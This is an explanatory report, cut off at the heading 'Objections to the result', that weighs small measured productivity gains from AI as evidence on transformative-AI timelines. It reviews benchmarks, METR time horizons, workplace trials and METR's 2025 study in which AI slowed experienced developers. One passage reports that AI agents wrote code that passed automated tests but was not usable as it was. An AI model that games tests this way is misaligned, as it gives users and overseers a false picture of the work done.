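# Modest measured productivity gains from AI as evidence against imminent transformation

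## The argument from small productivity gains, and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and economists have since tried to measure how much more people produce with it. They have run experiments on individual tasks, linked surveys to payroll records, questioned executives and examined the national accounts. Most of the gains they have found are smaller than one would expect from the rapid improvement of the models. Some people infer that if AI has added so little to output so far, AI that would remake the economy is probably a long way off.

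Set out in full, the argument has three steps.

1. The productivity gains that researchers have measured from AI are small or mixed.
2. If transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did) were close, those gains would be larger by now.
3. So transformative AI is probably not close.

"Mixed" is a fair word for the large literature that the opening claim summarizes. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Imas, reviews the research up to March 2026. Most studies of particular tasks and jobs find gains, ranging from modest to more than 50%, although in one 2025 trial AI slowed experienced developers down. Imas at first saw no clear evidence of these gains in economy-wide statistics, but by March he thought there were signs of them in the newest US figures.

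People seldom state the inference as baldly as the numbered version does. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who studied chatbots in Danish workplaces, wrote that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". The newsletter Faster, Please! quotes this line and replies that slow gains are what economists would expect. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, the management writers Hamel and Zanini (2026) treat predictions of mass worker displacement, imminent human-level AI and unprecedented productivity growth all as hype. The economist Acemoglu (2024) had argued in May of that year that neither theory nor data supported the more exuberant forecasts of the time.

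### Benchmark scores and national statistics

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, so that researchers can compare models. The 50 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* come from professional mathematicians, and one problem can take an expert weeks. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, set a record of 13% on the test. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version in September 2026. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

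A score depends on the setup as well as the model. OpenAI also advertised 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded that figure with an adapter for the provider's model and 62.7% with its own standard software, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). As models exhaust one benchmark, researchers build a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026 and gives each model a budget of $300 per problem. Astra settled two of them, or 3%.

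METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in hours of human work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines METR's "50% time horizon" as the time people need for the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at jobs that take a human engineer five hours. It doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. Fithian also calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

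By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stood at about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but in March she called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress continues exponentially where a computer can check the answer, but that judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

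Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far". They mostly completed their analysis in June, before Astra came out.

### Why people look for gains

Economists expect AI to raise productivity because they class it with electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer as a general purpose technology, meaning one with uses across all sorts of production. The think tank EIG points out that earlier general purpose technologies sped up productivity growth and, with it, the rise in living standards. Carollo and colleagues say such technologies spread widely, lead to many further inventions and steadily improve at their core, and they find all three traits in AI.

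A great deal of money also depends on the answer. Hamel and Zanini put spending on AI infrastructure at more than $1 trillion by the end of 2026. A Federal Reserve (2026) note from July describes financial markets that react strongly to each piece of AI news, while output and employment data show limited signs of broad change. The note proposes indicators to watch, including productivity and jobs, for whether "transformative effects" have begun. The claim that gains would be larger by now if transformative AI were close also treats productivity as an indicator, so it takes small gains as evidence that transformative AI is not close.

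Many officials consider AI's measured effect on productivity small. In *The AI Moment?*, a February 2026 speech, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly said that most studies of the whole economy find limited evidence of an AI effect, and that even firms that call AI useful see little sign of transformative gains. Economists had similar trouble finding productivity gains from computers. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and Humlum and Vestergaard apply the remark to AI.

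### The terms

**Labor productivity** is output per hour worked. Suppose a translation office delivers 200,000 words a week from 400 hours of work, or 500 words an hour. It buys new computers and software and then delivers 250,000 words in the same 400 hours. Its labor productivity has risen by 25%.

Part of that rise comes from the new equipment, however. **Total factor productivity**, or TFP, is the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. The standard approximation is

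TFP growth ≈ output growth − *a* × capital growth − (1 − *a*) × growth in hours,

where *a* is capital's share of income, often about one third. If the office's stock of equipment grew by 30%, capital accounts for about 10 points of the 25 and TFP for the other 15. With AI the two measures can drift far apart, since a country that builds a great many data centers adds to its capital whether or not anyone works better as a result.

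**Transformative AI** means AI with a very large economic effect, for example making growth several times faster than before. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At 10% a year it doubles in about seven, and a change of that order would count as transformative. Most forecasts that economists dispute are far smaller. For example, Acemoglu (2024) disputed a Goldman Sachs prediction that generative AI would raise world output by 7% over a decade, or about 0.7% a year. Hamel and Zanini expect an impact on the scale of the internet and smartphones, which is large but still well short of transformative.

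Two related usages cause confusion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to ability, which Hamel and Zanini describe as a machine that can outperform people at virtually every intellectual task. Some economists also use "transformative" more loosely. In a 2026 article summarized by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

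**Timelines** are estimates of how many years remain before transformative AI. In December 2026, someone who gives even odds of its arrival by the end of 2030 has a median timeline of four years. If they give even odds by the end of 2046 instead, their median is twenty years. People with very different medians can agree on all the current data.

A **randomized controlled trial** is an experiment in which chance decides who, or which task, gets the AI tool. Imas summarizes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which 105,934 women were randomly assigned to either the standard procedure, where two radiologists read every scan, or a procedure with AI support. In the standard group, radiologists made 109,692 readings and found 262 cancers at screening. In the AI group, they made 61,248 readings, 44% fewer, and found 338 cancers. Because assignment was random, the AI-supported procedure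 is the natural explanation for the difference. Without random assignment, the cause would be harder to identify. For example, in a survey Imas cites, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing managers with their staff. This distortion is called a selection effect.

Luck can still mislead when samples are small, so researchers report a **confidence interval**, the range of true values with which the data are compatible, usually at a level of 95%. METR's estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reports, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A measured productivity gain is not statistically significant if its interval includes zero, because the data are then compatible with no gain at all. This was the case in a trial with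 52 software engineers, also in Imas's survey, where those with AI finished about two minutes sooner.

An **AI agent** is a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own. A chatbot may suggest a reply to a customer and leave the rest to a person, whereas an agent opens the customer's record, updates it and moves on to the next. OpenAI's examples for Astra include filling out online forms, installing and testing software, and fixing problems as they appear on the screen.

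### From one task to a whole economy

Researchers can measure productivity gains on a single task, over a worker's week, in a firm's results or in a nation's accounts. A large gain at one level can accompany a small gain at the next, so "AI raises productivity by 40%" means little unless the reader knows which level it refers to.

The Swedish trial measured a task, the reading of scans. A radiologist also does other things, and so does everyone else. Imas gives the case of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews, sit in meetings and coordinate with colleagues. The arithmetic is simple. If a share *s* of the working week speeds up by a factor *k*, and the rest stays as it was, the worker's output rises by a factor of

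1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If coding takes up 40% of a worker's week and its speed doubles, the worker's overall productivity rises by 25%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise it by only about 67%.

A firm's results also depend on its customers, its rivals and the owner's judgment. Imas reports a five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, some of whom received an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 through WhatsApp. On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those that had been doing badly lost 8 to 10%.

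The gain for the whole economy also depends on how many people use AI and how much. In a US survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which Imas also covers, 23% of employed respondents had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and users estimated that it saved them 5 to 6% of their hours. Averaged over all workers, that is roughly 1.4% of working time, or less than seven minutes a day. Output may rise by less than that because, as the three economists note, some workers may take the saved time as leisure.

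Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, called this gap between task-level results and economy-wide outcomes the central analytical challenge. He gave three reasons for the gap: firms adopt AI unevenly, they need to make other investments to profit from it, and the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones it helps most.

The ten cases that follow move up this ladder. The first are experiments on set tasks, followed by the 2025 trial with experienced developers, the attempt to repeat it, and a software company that set out to double its output. Danish payroll records and a survey of about six thousand executives cover thousands of workplaces, while Acemoglu's estimate and the US productivity figures cover the whole economy. The last two cases are AI research inside Anthropic, where a speedup could hasten AI progress, and freelance projects that AI agents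 carry out from start to finish.

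## Randomized trials from 2022 to 2025 that found AI assistants saved time

The first trials of AI assistants, mostly run between 2022 and 2024, gave encouraging results. They tested tools that are now several generations old: code completion, a customer support aid built on GPT-3, a chatbot running GPT-4, and an early assistant for office software. The gains they measured are poor estimates of how much AI helps a worker in December 2026. The trials matter as history because they shaped expectations, and later results looked disappointing largely by comparison.

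### Experiments on set tasks

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly gave some of them Copilot. Each was asked to write a simple HTTP server, the program that answers a browser's request for a web page. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed, and a server counted as finished once it passed twelve automatic tests. In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Participants estimated the gain at only 35%.

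The test conditions were favorable to Copilot because the instructions specified the server completely, the server didn't have to handle real network traffic, and nobody had to fit it into an existing product. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google engineers to build a service that logs messages to Google's internal storage, starting from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code. Half of them used three AI features in their editor, and the other half worked with those features switched off. The AI group averaged 96 minutes and the other group 114, a statistically significant difference. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI tools, the researchers estimated that the AI group took about 21% less time,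 but the interval ran from 40% less to 3% more, so it included zero. They also acknowledge the risk of bias in evaluating their own company's tools.

The largest of these experiments, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks about developing a product and bringing it to market, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

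The researchers also gave consultants a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4, because solving it required combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between tasks that a model can and can't do. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it, and workers who can't tell which side a task is on will trust the model when they shouldn't. According to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, the working paper came out in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026, when GPT-4 was three years old.

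### Studies of ordinary work

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their jobs rather than exercises. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer had each given GitHub Copilot to a randomly chosen group of their developers, and they shared the data. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a packaged change to a code base, submitted for review before it becomes part of the product.

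Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result, 27%, was statistically significant on its own. Accenture's was 18% and the manufacturer's 54%, both with very wide margins of error. Accenture had also abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Including the remaining data from that experiment lowers the pooled estimate to 21%.

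Many developers with access never used the tool, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who received an invitation with everyone who didn't, which keeps the benefit of random assignment. They then divided the difference by the share of people who used the tool because of the invitation. If an invitation raises average output by 10% and gets 40% of people to start using the tool, the estimated effect on a user is 10% / 0.4 = 25%.

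The researchers also used difference-in-differences, a method for data without randomization that compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. It gave an estimate of 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% in the experiment, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The experimental estimates are noisy, so chance may explain part of the disagreement, but difference-in-differences can evidently err in either direction.

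The best-known study of customer support wasn't a randomized trial, which is a reason for some caution. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered customers' chats for a company that sells business software. The company introduced its GPT-3 tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The tool monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. This is a better outcome measure than most, because a chat counts only if the agent solves the customer's problem.

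The broadest trial covered general office work. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub Copilot that puts AI into email, documents and video meetings. Over six months, workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours per week on email, from an average of 11.7 hours. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours for regular users, who used the tool in at least half of the weeks. That estimate uses the same kind of scaling as Cui and colleagues, which attributes the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

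Workers with access gained longer stretches without email, almost four hours a week for regular users. They didn't spend less time in meetings or answer more email conversations, and the data don't show that they completed more documents. Microsoft's records contain actions but no content, so what workers did with those hours is unknown. The trial therefore found that access saved time, but not that it increased output.

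The measured saving depends on how time is counted. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, January 2025) covered 56 of the firms and counted only the minutes people spent reading emails. By that count, users saved about half an hour a week. They also finished documents 12% faster. The later analysis counted whole email sessions, including pauses of up to 15 minutes between messages, which seems to explain most of the difference between half an hour and 3.6 hours.

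### Why novices usually gained most

In customer support, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more issues per hour with the tool. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the model captures the habits of the best agents and passes them on to the rest, so the best agents get suggestions much like what they would have written anyway. Several of their findings fit this explanation. With the tool, agents with two months of experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months, and weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of stronger agents. During software outages, agents who had used the tool still performed better than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned from it.

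Peng and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced programmers. At the Boston Consulting Group, consultants with below-average scores improved by 43% and those with above-average scores by 17%. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimated gains of 27% to 39% for newer developers, depending on the measure, and 8% to 13% for longer-serving ones. But the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, and the longer-serving developers were also more likely to stop using the tool after trying it.

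*AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and work by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), suggests another explanation, that novices may hand in the model's output unchanged on simple tasks ("passive pasting"). The measured gain would then be the difference between the novice's own work and the model's, and the novice would be no better at the job than before. The outage results count against this explanation in customer support, but it could well be right for one-off exercises.

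Senior engineers at Google, if anything, gained more from AI than junior ones, though the difference wasn't significant. Paradis and colleagues, who ran the trial, suggest that AI couldn't yet close the skill gap on a complex task because engineers still had to understand a large system to check the generated code. In the Kenyan experiment with small business owners, too, the assistant helped those who were already doing well.

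*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the weakest agents improved most. But the top fifth of agents got lower customer ratings once they had the tool, and more of their customers had to come back. A disruption of routines that already worked well is a more plausible cause than blind trust in the AI, because these agents used the tool less than their colleagues did and doubted it more.

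Novices gain most when the model's draft is better than their own and needs little change. When the draft has to be checked against a complicated background, experienced workers have an advantage. The small gains of experts in the early trials also reflect the limits of the models then available. Experts have little use for suggestions that are worse than their own work, so better models could help them more.

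### Why effects were larger in the laboratory

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gains at 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. In programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, observe that every study of a broader population has come in below the figure of roughly 55% from the HTTP server.

The 55.8% reduction in time and the 26% increase in pull requests are in different units, which hides part of the gap between them. A person who needs 55.8% less time works 2.26 times as fast and could produce 126% more per hour, which is the figure to compare with 26%.

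The laboratory and field results can still both be right, because Copilot speeds up only the coding part of a developer's week. If coding again takes up 40% of the week and becomes 2.26 times as fast, total output rises by 29%, close to what Cui and colleagues measured. The 40% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes developers put all the time they save into more work. Cui and colleagues expect only some of it to go into additional coding.

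The choice of tasks also matters. Researchers usually pick tasks that suit the tool, and more than 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined ones. They also tell participants to use the tool and give them one thing to do. At work, people have to find out for themselves which parts of the job benefit, and some don't try the tool at all. In each of the three company experiments with GitHub Copilot, around 30% to 40% of the developers didn't try it. Paradis and colleagues think their effect was smaller than Peng and colleagues' mainly because they tested Google employees, whereas Peng and colleagues tested freelancers with much more varied experience.

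Coordination is a further obstacle. Participants saved time on email but not on meetings, where they used Copilot most. Dillon and colleagues attribute this to the fact that workers can change how they handle email on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with access. Use also varied widely by employer. At one firm the average participant with access used the tool in 6% of the weeks, and at another in 75%. A worker's firm predicted use better than industry or previous work habits did. Dillon and colleagues expect larger changes once organizations rearrange their work around AI, but their experiment couldn't test that.

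### What counts of output miss

The developer trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the manufacturer rely on counts that software records automatically, which can rise even when a developer builds the same thing. Without AI, a developer might build a login page with 300 lines of code, three commits (saved changes) and one pull request. With AI, she might build the same page with 500 lines because the assistant writes longer code, six commits because she wants to be able to undo its suggestions, and two pull requests because she submits the page in two parts. Her lines of code would rise by 67%, and her commits and pull requests would double.

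Each count has a weakness. Counting lines of code rewards length, although good programmers often improve a program by deleting some. The number of commits depends on how often a person likes to save. Pull requests are the best of the three measures, because each one normally delivers something and a colleague reviews it. Cui and colleagues defend them because their typical size stays fairly stable within an organization. Random assignment ensures that both groups start with similar habits, but the tool itself may change how its users divide up their work, and so change the size of their pull requests.

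The results show how far such measures can diverge. With Copilot, pull requests rose by 26%, commits by 14% and builds (the step that turns code into a running program) by 38%. At Accenture, builds rose by 92% while the share that succeeded fell. One possible reason is that developers accepted suggestions, ran the program to see whether it worked, and tried again, which would raise their measured activity.

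An AI assistant that lets one developer submit twice as much code also gives colleagues more code to review. Michels and colleagues cite records from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individuals made lasting gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains. The records don't come from an experiment, so AI may not be the only cause of these trends. Michels and colleagues also distinguish the share of code that AI writes from productivity. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from a little over a quarter in late 2024, but the company could have written just as much code without AI.

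Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical paper used five. Even task completion time was reported in seconds, as a percentage change or on an opinion scale. Readers can therefore often compare only the direction of two results, so the difference between 26% in one trial and 21% in another means little. Of the findings based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.

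One remedy is to fix the list of tasks before randomly assigning which ones a developer may do with AI, so that splitting up the work can't inflate the task count. METR did this in its 2025 trial with experienced developers.

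## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on a METR trial of AI tools from the first half of 2025. Experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish a task when they could use AI, but they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Those tools are now more than a year and a half old, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers in December 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured remains more relevant, because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking people how much time it saves them.

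### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits. They earned $150 an hour for taking part.

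Each developer listed real work, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the list was already fixed, nobody could define easier tasks for one condition than for the other. Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

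When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers provided subscriptions and a short live training session. When AI was not allowed, developers could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but they could still use search engines.

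A task ended when the code was ready to be merged into the project, usually after another contributor had reviewed it. This standard was stricter than the one in the early GitHub Copilot trial, where freelancers wrote an HTTP server that had to pass twelve automatic tests. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked before and after review.

Becker and colleagues compare their trial with six earlier studies of AI coding tools. Theirs was the only one that combined recent models, real tasks, developers who knew the code well and an outcome defined in advance. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke praises the choice of tools, since many studies at the time still relied on GPT-4o or even GPT-3.5.

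### Why the raw gap was 34% and the estimate 19%

The researchers wanted to know the percentage change in completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

A value of −50% would mean that tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% would mean that they take twice as long. The "19% slower" in most summaries therefore means that tasks took 19% more time. Speed fell by about 16%, because 1/1.19 is 0.84.

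Dividing the two raw averages gives a 34% slowdown with AI, but the coin flips happened to allow AI on somewhat harder tasks. The developers had forecast that, without AI, the tasks in the AI group would take 116 minutes on average and the other tasks 106 minutes. Chance could easily produce this difference of about 9%, but it still inflates the raw ratio. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 reduces the gap to roughly 22%.

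Becker and colleagues made this correction with a regression:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε.

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between tasks with and without AI that developers expected to be equally long. It is about 0.17, and converting it back from logarithms gives *S* = e^β − 1 = 19%. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip can't have influenced them. The logarithms probably explain the remaining step from 22% to 19%, because they compare times proportionally, so a handful of tasks that overran by hours count for less than in a plain average.

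METR (2026) restates the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The whole range is a slowdown, but its lower end is close to no effect. Becker and colleagues got a somewhat wider interval with a method that allows for chance in which developers took part. The evidence that AI slowed these developers is therefore real but not overwhelming, and the exact figure of 19% deserves little weight.

The estimate held up better against doubts about the data. Using the length of screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from reported times on the same tasks. Some tasks were still awaiting review when the study ended, so the researchers had to guess how much work remained. Assuming an hour of further work on these tasks in one condition and none in the other changed the estimated slowdown only to 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

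### What people expected and what they believed afterwards

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. The researchers also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers. The experts received a detailed description of the trial, including the projects and how many participants had used Cursor before. The economists predicted a 39% reduction, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

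After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had reduced their task times by 20%. In fact, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes on average with it. A developer who spent 119 minutes and believed this was 20% less than usual must have thought the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. People can time the work they have done, but they have to guess how long it would have taken otherwise, and these developers guessed much too high.

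The developers were far too optimistic about AI's average effect, but their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. The slowdown shrank steadily as the time they expected AI to save grew, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

METR (2025) says it considered leading with this misjudgment and playing down the slowdown. The evidence for the misjudgment is stronger, because even the most favorable end of the interval, a 2% increase in completion time, is far from the 20% decrease that developers reported. METR also expected the misjudgment to apply in more settings than the size of the slowdown would. It kept the slowdown in the headline because it trusted the measurement and because the result was in some tension with its earlier work on the length of tasks that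 AI agents can complete.

One trial can't show that people always overrate AI, and participants in Peng and colleagues' HTTP server experiment underestimated how much time it had saved them. It is safer to conclude that self-reported savings are unreliable in both directions, even from skilled people who have just done the work. That applies to the US survey in which workers estimated their own time savings from generative AI. METR's participants also gave a single overall figure after the study ended, so faulty memory may have added to their error.

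The developers may have thought AI sped them up partly because it made the work feel easier. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief in its speed fully explains this, and think the developers were getting something of value from it.

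### Where the time went

To see what developers did with the extra time, the researchers had people watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label each activity to within about ten seconds. After they removed recordings with technical faults, cheating or badly mismatched times, 84 hours covering 74 tasks remained.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for its output and reviewing the result. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often.

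Tasks took longer with AI, so the same share of time represents more minutes. Newman (2025), who had early access to the paper, adjusts for this in *Not So Fast*. By his reading, developers using AI spent about as many minutes as they did without it on testing, debugging and managing versions of the code, and considerably more minutes idle, perhaps because waiting for the AI broke their concentration. They saved a modest amount of time on research and writing code, but lost more than that to prompting, waiting and reviewing.

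Reviewing and waiting can't account for the whole slowdown. On the task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, they take up 13% of the longer time, or about 15 minutes. The developer lost 19 minutes despite saving some time on coding, so prompting and idle time must account for a good deal of the added time.

The labeled recordings aren't a perfect sample, however. Labeling is slow, so the researchers started with the shorter videos, and they told Newman that the breakdown omits many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns. It covers fairly ordinary tasks and may reveal little about the ones that went badly wrong.

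### The five explanations with evidence behind them

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, unclear or mixed evidence for ten, and evidence against six. They call this analysis speculative and warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, because each test uses only part of the data.

**Too much optimism about AI.** Developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed. If they had noticed it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the effect would have been close to zero. They kept using it because they thought it was helping. The other four explanations are reasons why AI might not help much, but this one is needed to explain why developers lost time using an optional tool.

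AI slowed developers more on the types of task they knew well, according to ratings they had given in advance, and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. An expert who already knows which line to change gains little from an assistant that has to find it. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. But another said of his own specialized part of a project that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

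Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex code bases. They said it edited the wrong parts of long files and, in one large reorganization of code, introduced as many errors as it fixed. This evidence is weaker because it consists of participants' impressions and a comparison with earlier trials, in which people mostly built something small and new.

The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor suggested. All of them reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters read every line. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem, then threw the code away and did the job by hand.

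Suppose that requesting and checking a suggestion takes five minutes, and that the developer can use 44% of suggestions. A usable suggestion then has to save more than about eleven minutes (5 / 0.44) for the developer to save time overall. An expert who could have written the code in ten minutes would lose time on average, even though nearly half the suggestions are usable.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on AI agents working on their own on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't easily usable as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. Many benchmarks score code only by whether it passes automatic tests, so such work counts as a success. This is one way a model can score well while its user gains little.

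Developers who have worked on a project for years know things about it that aren't written down. One participant knew that a particular line had to stay to keep the software compatible with older versions. The model didn't have this information, and he found it very hard to explain. Another said that AI often acted like a new contributor and put its changes in the wrong place.

### The explanations that remained open or failed

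The remaining 16 explanations include most of the usual suspicions about the trial.

| Possible explanation | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participants overused AI because they were in an experiment | Unclear | Some said so, but those who used AI as usual also slowed down |
| The tasks were unlike normal work | Unclear | Developers called them standard but short |
| AI tempted developers to do more than the task required | Unclear | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, a difference that chance could explain; those who admitted doing extra slowed down less |
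| Developers chose the order of their tasks | Unclear | Nobody reported saving one kind of task for when they were tired |
| Heavy AI users stayed away from the trial | Unclear | One participant said he would probably not join another |
| Developers traded speed for ease | Unclear | Reports about effort were mixed |
| AI-assisted code needed more repair after review | Unclear | 15 minutes of work after review against 9, not a significant difference |
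| Participants used AI less skillfully than most people | Unclear | Earlier experience with Cursor made no visible difference |
| AI responded too slowly | Unclear | Waiting took about 4% of the time |
| Better methods could have got more out of the models | Unclear | Participants used little computing power per request, but so did people in trials that found gains |
| Developers had to work in an unfamiliar editor | Unlikely | Those who used similar editors in both conditions took 24% longer |
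| Developers cheated, or ignored AI when they could use it | Unlikely | AI appeared in 3 of 54 recordings where it was banned; developers did without it in 16% of those where it was allowed |
| Developers abandoned tasks selectively | Unlikely | Those who finished all their tasks took 21% longer |
| Reported times were inaccurate | Unlikely | Screen recordings gave a similar result |
| The statistical method produced the result | Unlikely | Other methods also found a slowdown |
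| The models were out of date | Unlikely | Developers mostly used leading models of the time |

Newman considers another possibility, that developers worked unusually hard without AI to beat the machine. He would expect that enthusiasm to fade during the trial and the slowdown to shrink, but the slowdown persisted. Developers were also paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry with or without AI. Becker and colleagues had considered a bonus for each finished task, but feared it would encourage developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

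### Objections to the result

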